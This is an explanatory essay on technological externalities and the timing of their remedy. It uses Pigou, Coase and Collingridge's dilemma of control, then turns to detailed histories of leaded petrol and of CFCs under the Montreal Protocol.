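# Externalities from rapid technological deployment, and whether societies can govern them in time

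## What an externality is and why the timing of a remedy matters

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in its price. For example, a motorist pays for petrol but not for the harm his exhaust does to people who breathe it. Economists have studied such costs for about a century and have several remedies for them. New technologies make it hard to apply a remedy in time because people often learn how a technology affects outsiders only after it has spread, when factories, jobs and habits already depend on it. Leaded petrol, which poisoned even people who had never bought it, was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

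### Private and social cost

The standard account of externalities comes from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the English economist Pigou. He built on Alfred Marshall's idea of "external economies", as *Anatomy of Market Failure I* recounts. Pigou compared the private net product of an investment with its social net product. The private net product is what the last unit of investment earns for the investor. The social net product is what that unit adds for everybody, including people who had no part in the deal. The two differ when someone who serves a paying customer also helps or harms third parties, and nobody can charge them for the help or make the producer compensate them for the harm.

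His best-known example is factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople pay for extra washing and artificial light. He also listed benefits that providers aren't paid for. Ships steer by a lighthouse without paying a toll, and the public gets most of the gain from scientific research. A new technology often has both external costs and external benefits, so slowing it down can also hurt outsiders.

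Suppose a factory earns 10 on each unit it makes, and its smoke does 15 of damage to the neighbours. The owner keeps producing because he gains 10 per unit, while the town as a whole loses 5. A tax of 15 per unit turns his gain into a loss of 5, so he stops. A legal duty to pay the neighbours 15 per unit has the same effect on his decision, but any money goes to them instead of the treasury. Now suppose a filter that costs 4 per unit removes the smoke. If the tax is on smoke, the owner fits the filter and keeps 6 per unit, but a tax on output is due with or without the filter, so he closes the factory even though it could have run cleanly.

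Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, observed that most economists had taken Pigou's analysis to mean that the factory owner should be liable for the damage. A private deal could also work. If the owner earns 10 per unit and the smoke does 15 of damage, the neighbours might pay him 12 per unit to stop, leaving him 2 better off and them 3 better off. Such a deal, known as Coasian bargaining, requires that there be few enough neighbours to negotiate and that they know the smoke is hurting them. A tax or a damages claim likewise requires somebody to know that the damage is roughly 15 and not zero. That knowledge is often missing when a technology is new.

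Governments have four main instruments for dealing with externalities. A tax charges producers for the harm they cause and lets them choose how to reduce it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A standard sets a limit that every producer must meet, such as a maximum amount of lead in a litre of petrol. Approval before sale requires producers to show a public authority that a product is safe. Taxes and liability have limits, for instance when the damage exceeds everything the firm owns. The instruments also differ in timing. A regulator can refuse approval before anyone is harmed, while a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed.

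### Losses that pass through prices

Pigou explained why a firm's loss of customers to a better competitor usually isn't an externality, even though the loss is real and caused by people the firm never dealt with. His example was the canal companies, whose allies wanted railways to compensate them. Suppose a canal charges 12 to carry a load and spends 8 on running costs, clearing 4. To take that load away permanently, a railway has to charge less than 8, because at any higher price the canal would cut its own price rather than lose the business. The shipper then saves more than the 4 that the canal owner loses. Counting the owner's loss as a social cost while leaving out the shipper's gain would have blocked the railways for no good reason. Economists now call effects of this kind pecuniary externalities.

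The distinction matters for jobs. When an employer replaces a worker with cheaper software, the worker loses a wage, the employer saves money, and competition passes some of the saving on to customers. If the worker finds comparable work, Pigou's reasoning applies. Fairness may still justify unemployment pay or retraining, but the worker's loss is no reason to think that firms automate too much.

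Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that layoffs carry an externality because laid-off workers are also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the sector sells less. In the paper's illustrative proportions, a worker earns 100 and an AI system does the job for 30, so the firm saves 70 before the cost of fitting the system in. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from a new job or from benefits, and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the sector's goods. The sector therefore loses 35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that made the layoff bears only 3.5 of that loss, and its rivals bear 31.5. Each firm weighs 70 against 3.5 and automates, even if it foresees exactly what the others will do. As the number of firms grows, they come to automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. The remedy in the model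 is a tax equal to the loss that each firm ignores, which is 31.5 per job in this example.

This is a theoretical result, and nobody has yet shown that the effect is large in a real economy. There is also some reason to doubt that it should be called an externality. In the baseline model, the lost spending lowers the price rivals receive but leaves their output unchanged, and whoever is still buying gains from the lower price. The paper's measure of welfare adds up profits and wages but omits that gain, which is close to the mistake in the canal owners' argument. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the distortion survives several extensions, including one in which owners spend part of their profits in the sector. They also cite a different mechanism from Beraja and Zorzi that seems less open to this objection. Displaced workers who cannot borrow suffer more than they need to while looking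 for new work, and firms ignore that suffering when deciding how fast to automate. On either account, the lost wage alone does not make a layoff an externality.

### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Much of the later difficulty comes from entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits and interests around a technology.

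Writers on technology policy often cite the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that they pay much less attention to Collingridge's proposed response. He took error to be unavoidable and, rather than relying on better forecasts, asked which technologies a society could most easily correct.

He advised keeping options open, so that no single technology becomes indispensable. A system of many small units leaves more options open than a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. He also favoured designs that tolerate error, meaning that people can discover a mistake and correct it quickly, and lose little compared with having chosen correctly at the start. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off. He treated long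 lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

He also wanted societies to manage entrenchment, including by monitoring technologies that have already spread and being willing to reverse deep commitments. His account of electricity planning shows how a commitment can reinforce itself. Planners forecast high demand and build extra power stations as a precaution. Demand then rises as consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast appears to have been right. Deference to a single expert can have a similar effect. In the 1930s, for example, one dominant scientist's work led to a mistaken "safe" level of exposure to lead.

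Following the advice to use small, flexible units means giving up economies of scale. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. His preference for small steps is also hard to apply to problems such as climate change, which seem to need large changes quickly.

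The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats knowledge and control as conditions that vary from case to case. Some new machines do harm in familiar ways. If a machine burns fuel, chemists can predict much of what comes out of the exhaust before anyone sells it. Civilian nuclear power is an exception for a different reason. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a severe accident with much confidence, but the plants were few, their operators were technically competent, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety controls in principle. The article finds more trouble where scientists discover a new mechanism of harm, where the damage depends on how people choose to use a technology, and where the technology is hard to define, as with artificial intelligence. This seems a fair correction, since the dilemma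 describes a strong tendency with exceptions common enough to be worth studying.

### Cultural lag and the pacing problem

Two ideas are often confused with Collingridge's. The older is "cultural lag", which the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed in 1922. He held that material conditions, such as machines and factories, usually change first, and that the laws and customs adapted to them follow after a delay. His main case was industrial accidents in the United States. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could escape liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Ogburn judged that accidents were numerous enough to need a compensation system by 1850–70. American states mostly adopted such systems around 1915, about half a century later. Assuming constant accident rates, he estimated that some 300,000 men died in industrial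 work between 1870 and 1910.

Ogburn attributed that delay to the division of society into groups. Workers needed the change, but society as a whole had to make it, and wealthier people could expect to pay for it. Ignorance does not explain the delay, since Germany had a working scheme in 1884. A society can therefore be decades late in remedying a harm it understands well.

Critics found Ogburn's idea subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception. The study attributes the idea's long popularity partly to the way it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. The criticism has force because someone has to decide when the law *should* have changed, and Ogburn admitted that this starting point was hard to determine.

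The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the law and the agencies that govern it. By the time an agency has written a rule for one version of a product, firms may be selling another that the rule does not fit. Collingridge's dilemma can arise even when a technology changes slowly. The lead compound in petrol stayed much the same for decades, yet governments still found it hard to remove. The distinction affects the remedy because faster or more flexible rule-making helps with the pacing problem but does little about a harm that nobody has yet discovered.

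### Measuring the delay

Four dates make it possible to compare one technology with another without first deciding when the law should have changed.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| First wide deployment | The technology enters general use |
| First credible warning | Public evidence of harm appears that other specialists can examine |
| First binding rule | A restriction takes effect that the law enforces; a voluntary pledge does not count |
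| Substantial end of the harm | Most of the harm has stopped, or "not yet" |

The time between a technology's wide deployment and the end of its harm can be divided into three lags. The warning lag runs from wide deployment to the first credible warning, and is negative if the warning came first. The decision lag runs from that warning to the first binding rule. The recovery lag runs from the rule until the harm has substantially ended. A long warning lag suggests that people knew too little about the harm, while a long decision lag means that evidence existed but binding action was slow to follow. The recovery lag depends on how long the old equipment stays in use and how long the damage persists. Measuring these lags takes some judgement, because people can argue about which warning was credible and whether a rule in one city or country should count, but the publications and statutes themselves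 are dated.

Suppose the factory makes 1,000 units a year, and its neighbours discover the damage after 20 years and win a tax after another 10. The tax of 15 per unit would have been correct from the first day. During the 10-year decision lag alone, the neighbours suffer damage of 150,000, and the town as a whole is 50,000 poorer after counting the owner's earnings. If soot in the soil keeps harming the neighbours for 30 years after the chimney stops, the recovery lag is as long as the other two lags combined, and the harm does not end until 60 years after the factory opened.

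That last complication depends on whether the harm is reversible, meaning that it fades within years or decades once the activity stops. Much air pollution is reversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. Tighter controls reduced the annual toll, though they could not undo earlier deaths. The article cautions that regulating late and then catching up works only where natural systems do not collapse suddenly or pass a point of no return.

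Civilisational destabilisation is at the far end of the scale. It is a lasting loss, across many countries, of the ability to keep order, supply essentials and correct mistakes, but it falls short of extinction. A war or an epidemic that kills millions does not meet this definition if governments and supplies recover afterwards. Losing the ability to correct mistakes would be especially serious, because taxes, courts, standards and regulators work only if a society can still notice a harm and enforce a decision about it.

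The precautionary principle applies when waiting for proof could mean acting too late. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Some versions also require developers to prove that a technology is safe. The basic version does not specify how much evidence should trigger action, what the action should be, or how much a society should give up for it.

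## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Tetraethyl lead is a compound added to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In 1925, American public health experts argued about how much evidence it should take to keep leaded petrol off the market. Several of them wanted its makers to show that it was safe before selling it, but the makers sold it anyway. By the mid-1930s most American petrol contained lead, and by the 1970s so did almost all petrol sold worldwide.

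### Why General Motors chose lead

In a petrol engine, a spark lights the compressed fuel and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Knock happens when the last of the fuel ignites by itself before the flame reaches it. The jump in pressure makes a metallic noise, wastes power and can damage the engine. Higher compression gets more work out of each litre but makes knock more likely. Tetraethyl lead breaks down in the heat and forms lead oxide, which interrupts the reactions that cause self-ignition. The lead would have coated the inside of the engine, so the makers mixed in other chemicals that carried it out with the exhaust.

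The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) dates the first engine test of leaded petrol to December 1921, at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. General Motors was second to Ford in car sales and wanted a more powerful Cadillac. Its chemist Thomas Midgley, who later invented CFC refrigerants, had found the lead compound in an old German patent. Sales began in 1923. The next year General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

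Midgley knew of at least one alternative to lead. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection of late warnings, reports that in October 1921 he drove a high-compression car fuelled by petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol to a meeting of engineers, and told them that alcohol burned cleanly without knocking. By April 1925 Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, were falsely claiming that science knew of no other material that would do the job. Unpublished American government tests in 1933 found that petrol with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

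Lead may well have been the cheapest way to stop knock, if exhaust emissions are ignored. Midgley put the cost of alcohol made from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. A 20 per cent alcohol blend also needs about 250 times as much additive by volume as petrol with 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which became the accepted maximum.

### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

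In 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The service's head, the Surgeon General, wrote to General Motors to ask whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect.

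In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Five died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Workers also died at DuPont's plant and at the Dayton laboratory. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts total deaths at 17 or more. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. Managers blamed the men for being careless or working too hard, and said the public was in no danger. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the federal Bureau of Mines published animal tests that seemed to support them. General Motors had paid for the tests, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation approve drafts before publication. Critics, including the Surgeon General, thought the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

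The Surgeon General then called a conference in Washington in May 1925. It lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers argued that the country's progress depended on better fuel and that the deaths were a factory problem. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, whom Ethyl was paying as a consultant, said that 27 months of public use should already have produced some poisonings if there were going to be any.

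Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Haven Emerson of Columbia objected to counting only deaths, because lead could disable people without killing them. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on lead, pointed out that conditions can be controlled in a factory but not on the streets of a whole country. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought that only long and careful study could justify continuing with leaded petrol. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation replied that the additive was an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

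Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, but warned that longer exposure and wider use might produce a different result, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The finding was defensible on the evidence it had. The worse failure was that the Public Health Service then did none of this research. In 1926 the service recommended the 3-cubic-centimetre maximum, Ethyl agreed to it, and the pressure for a binding rule disappeared. When Rosner and Markowitz (1985) recounted the conference in *A 'gift of God'?*, most public health experts believed that the controversy had begun in the 1970s.

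### Forty years of evidence from one source

For the next four decades the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the research on tetraethyl lead. The main authority was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist in Cincinnati, whose laboratory started with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with men in other jobs at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and therefore couldn't be doing much harm. Critics had already objected that the second group was breathing the same fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and sought a better comparison in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too, and treated the amount he found as the natural level.

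Kehoe's measurements may have been sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow from them. Lead found in everyone may be harmless or may be harming everyone, and comparing people with each other cannot show which. Collingridge's warning about deferring to a single expert applies closely to Kehoe, who was still telling the US Senate in 1966 that leaded petrol posed no present hazard.

The Bayway deaths led to a ban within weeks because the victims were easy to identify, were all in one building, and had symptoms no doctor could miss. A child who has lost four or five IQ points looks like any other child, and no parent can trace the loss to passing cars. Nobody could sue or bargain over such harm. Only large population studies could have revealed it, and the companies that could have paid for them were selling the product. Because critics had to prove harm before anyone would act, every year without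 independent research helped the sellers.

In 1936, the Federal Trade Commission issued a restraining order that forbade competitors to criticise Ethyl's petrol and declared it entirely safe for the public. By then, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained Ethyl's lead additive, and the company refused to supply dealers who cut prices or sold alcohol blends. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1940, but the plant that made the main brand of alcohol blend had already closed in 1939.

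### Patterson and Needleman

The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old by measuring lead in minerals. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he looked for its source. He measured lead in deep-sea tuna, ancient mummies and Greenland ice, whose layers he could date. He and his colleagues concluded that people in the twentieth century carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 article he proposed calling modern levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels from before human pollution. On that view, Kehoe's Mexican farmers had been exposed to lead pollution too.

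The journal asked Kehoe to review the article, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson later said that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. He lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute soon after that visit. After his measurements, nobody could say what a population free of lead pollution would look like, although the measurements did not show that anybody was ill.

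Federal money for research on children became available around 1970, and Herbert Needleman used some of it to look for harm from lead. Blood tests mostly reflect recent exposure, so he measured the lead that had built up in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, by about five points. Industry spokesmen called the difference small, and for one child it may be, but it matters a good deal across millions. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70. If the average falls to 95, that share rises to 4.8 per cent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent.

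Needleman, whom the industry had attacked, co-wrote the European chapter, so its portrait of his opponents calls for some caution. The link between lead and IQ does not depend on his account. A pooled analysis of seven groups of children in several countries found that a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points. A further rise from 10 to 20 added considerably less, so the first few micrograms do the most damage. In the 1960s, American health officials considered a child's blood lead elevated only when it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre.

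### The American phase-down

Catalytic converters, rather than health research, started the phase-down. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cleaner exhausts, and General Motors announced that it would fit converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gas. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer had a reason to defend the additive. Medical staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that somebody would invent a converter that tolerated lead, so they pressed for a separate rule on health grounds.

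The EPA issued that rule in December 1973, requiring refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages. An industry advertisement that month claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the agency estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued and at first won, but an appeal court restored the rule in 1976. The judges held that under this law regulators should act before the harm occurs. Edsall and the other critics had asked for much the same thing in 1925.

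The phase-down produced evidence that nobody could have gathered beforehand. Between 1976 and 1980, lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. In the late 1970s, 77.8 per cent of children aged one to five had blood lead levels of at least 10 micrograms per decilitre. By the early 1990s, 4.4 per cent did. Manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans, but the reduction in petrol lead accounted for much of the change.

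In 1985 the EPA published a cost-benefit analysis of cutting the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. The agency estimated that in 1986 the change would cost refiners about $600 million and bring nearly $8 billion in benefits. Almost $6 billion of that came from lower blood pressure in adults, a newer and less certain finding. The remaining $1.9 billion was about three times the cost, and the largest part was cheaper car maintenance, because leaded fuel corrodes spark plugs and exhausts. The EPA left out the earnings that children lose when lead lowers their IQ, so the case for the rule was probably stronger than it looked.

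Tradable credits made the cut easier for refiners to accept. From 1982, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference as credits. With a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, a modern refinery making 100 million gallons at 0.9 grams per gallon had 20 million grams to sell. An older refinery could buy these credits and exceed the limit while it installed new equipment. Total lead stayed within the limit, and the refineries that could cut most cheaply cut first. In 1985 the EPA also let refiners save credits for later use, which rewarded early reductions. The scheme ended in 1987, once most of the adjustment was over, and the United States completed its phase-out in 1995.

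### The end of sales elsewhere

Germany limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and to 0.15 grams in 1976. In 1971 the British government received medical advice against letting lead levels rise, but it moved more slowly, possibly because Britain had the largest European plant making lead additives. In 1983 a well-funded public campaign and an approaching election persuaded the government to support unleaded petrol. Germany came to support the same policy because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests. If the two countries' positions had not coincided, the European directive of 1985 that made unleaded petrol available everywhere might have come later or not at all.

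Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. When the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign in 2002, 117 countries were still using it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). The campaign helped governments upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

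### How much harm lead has done

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated how much IQ Americans had lost to lead. The researchers used blood tests taken from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. There were no representative tests for children born from 1940 to 1975, so they predicted those children's blood lead from annual sales of leaded petrol, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ using pooled results from several countries, and multiplied by the number of people alive in 2015.

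The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 for each American. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 points. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 14.9 for white children. The weakest step is the prediction for years before 1976, because lead that had built up in soil may have affected children differently then. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, although petrol was the dominant source for most of the period.

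Global estimates vary far more. For 2019, the Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 0.9 million deaths to lead, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, while the economists Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated 5.5 million. The Hospitalist reports an uncertainty range of 2.3 to 8.3 million for their figure. Michael Brauer, who works on the Global Burden study, questioned the 5.5 million estimate in an interview with the public radio station WYSO (2023), but agreed that deaths among adults deserve more attention.

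The newest figure, for 2023, is more than 3.5 million deaths, mainly from heart disease, and WHO's *International Lead Poisoning Prevention Week* now cites it. Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally* reports that the researchers followed more than 42,000 American adults and related deaths to the lead stored in their bones. The risk of dying from heart disease was 16 per cent higher at 10 micrograms of lead per gram of bone, and 41 per cent higher at 25 micrograms, than it would be at pre-industrial levels. Earlier estimates were based on the assumption that lead damages the heart only by raising blood pressure, and counting other kinds of damage explains much of the increase from 0.9 million.

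These figures are uncertain. Poor people are often exposed to more lead and also have more heart disease for reasons unrelated to lead, and the Center for Global Development notes that few studies have tested directly whether lead causes the deaths. Lead probably kills at least hundreds of thousands of people a year, but nobody knows the number to within a factor of two or has worked out how much of it is due to petrol.

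The World Bank's *A World Without Lead* reports that children worldwide lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, with 95 per cent of the loss in low- and middle-income countries. Almost every country had stopped selling leaded petrol by then, so most of the loss must have come from other sources, such as battery recycling and paint, or from lead already in the soil.

The link to crime is weaker than the link to IQ. Needleman and others found more antisocial behaviour among adolescents who had absorbed more lead as children, and some economists have credited the phase-out with much of the fall in American crime since the early 1990s. UNEP also lists lower crime among the benefits of the ban, but cites no study. In 2022, Higney, Hanley and Moro pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies and found that the literature overstated the effect, because studies with striking results were more likely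 to be published. After correcting for this, they attributed 7 to 28 per cent of the fall in American homicide to lower lead. Lead probably raises crime somewhat, but it does not explain most of the decline.

### The four dates

| Date | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|
| First wide deployment | 1926, when sales resumed after the committee's report |
| First credible warning | 1925, at the Washington conference |
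| First binding rule | 1972, Germany's limit |
| Substantial end of the harm | Not yet; sales for cars ended in July 2021 |

The warning lag was minus one year and the decision lag was 47 years. The table omits Clark's 1922 letter because it was a private warning, and New York's 1924 ban because it did not last. The Oxford Lead Symposium names Japan as the first country to regulate the additive, which could make the decision lag slightly shorter. The recovery lag already exceeds 54 years. Lead leaves the blood fairly quickly once exposure stops, but it stays in bone for decades, and average bone lead peaked only around 2001. Americans born in the late 1960s and early 1970s, who took in the most lead as small children, are now in their fifties and approaching the ages at which heart disease becomes common.

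## Ozone-depleting gases and carbon dioxide

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and carbon dioxide are invisible gases that stay in the air for decades or longer and spread around the planet. Emissions of either gas do the same harm wherever they occur, so no country can protect itself by cutting only its own. Governments have phased out CFCs almost completely, yet carbon dioxide emissions are much higher than they were in 1992, when governments signed the first climate treaty. Because the two problems are physically so similar, comparing them helps show what else affects how fast governments act.

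### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. At the time, household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if a pipe leaked. CFCs were neither flammable nor poisonous, and by 1935 American manufacturers had sold some eight million refrigerators that used them. CFCs were later used in aerosol cans, foams, air conditioners and cleaning fluids. By 1974 factories worldwide were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs.

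The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them reach the stratosphere, 10 to 50 kilometres up. Rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight near the ground cannot break them apart. The stratosphere contains most of the world's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, which absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. High in this layer, the ultraviolet is strong enough to split a chlorine atom (Cl) off a CFC molecule, and the atom then goes through two reactions:

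Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine to destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a harmless compound. Bromine, which comes partly from the halons in fire extinguishers, destroys even more ozone per atom.

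Free oxygen atoms are plentiful only at great heights, so this cycle destroys little of the ozone lower down, where most ozone lies. Over Antarctica, chlorine destroys the lower ozone by another route. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, where it gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, says these clouds amplify the damage. Chlorine compounds that are harmless to ozone react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits that gas into atoms. So much chlorine monoxide then builds up that its molecules react in pairs, which releases the chlorine without the help of free oxygen atoms. Within weeks, most of the ozone between about 12 and 20 kilometres up disappears.

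### The warning of 1974 and the spray-can bans

The British scientist James Lovelock found a CFC wherever he sampled the air on a voyage from Britain to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972. He reported this in 1973 and saw "no conceivable hazard" in the gas. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would eventually go, and he and a young colleague, Mario Molina, looked for anything that might remove it.

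The only thing Molina and Rowland found that would break down CFCs was ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. In a June 1974 article in *Nature*, they calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and could build up to 10 to 30 times their concentration at the time, releasing enough chlorine to destroy a significant amount of ozone. Less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The warning was based on laboratory chemistry and calculations, and it implied that the damage would continue for decades after emissions stopped.

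Manufacturers disputed the theory. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but consumers could easily switch to pumps, roll-on deodorants or cans with cheaper propellants. Many had already done so when Oregon's ban on CFC sprays took effect in 1977. The federal government banned nearly all of them in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. The European Community asked less of its industry. It cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent and capped production capacity, which factories were not fully using.

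Interest then faded. The American bans had dealt with the use that consumers knew about, while use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. The scientific case also seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that steady emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but lowered the estimate to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when further regulation looked unlikely.

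### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025) but set no limits on any gas. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had dropped by about a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. One hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

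No model had predicted this. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them. Once they confirmed the readings, they published maps of the "hole," a region of very thin ozone the size of a continent.

When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. American aircraft flying into the hole from southern Chile that month measured sharp drops in ozone where chlorine monoxide rose. The results came out only after 24 countries and the European Community had signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. The signatories agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and the treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures".

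### How the treaty works

The original Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons. Industrial countries had to hold their CFC use at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Each gas counts according to the ozone it destroys. CFC-12, a refrigerant, counts as 1 per tonne and CFC-113, a solvent, as 0.8, so a country with a limit of 100 can use 100 tonnes of the first or 125 tonnes of the second. Governments could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which is fairly easy to check because there are customs records and only a small number of factories.

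The Montreal Protocol discourages countries from staying out and using cheap CFCs while others protect the ozone layer. It bars members from buying the gases from non-members or, from 1993, selling to them, and it restricts trade in products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that exports most of its refrigerators loses little by staying out if few others have joined. Each new member closes another market, until joining costs less than staying out. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and electronics, joined in 1992.

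Poorer countries had a different objection, which was that richer countries had released most of the CFCs already in the air. The Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, but China and India refused to join until the rich countries also agreed to pay. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the additional cost of compliance. If a factory line using CFCs costs $1 million and one using a substitute costs $1.3 million, the fund pays the $300,000 difference. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

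The members can also tighten the treaty without renegotiating it. Panels of scientists and engineers report to them at least every four years. A two-thirds majority can then speed up the cuts for a gas already on the list, and the decision binds every member. Adding a new gas takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. The members needed this flexibility because halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought the date forward to 1996.

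Industry first replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because this remedy for one externality had contributed to another, members adopted the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs in stages. The amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

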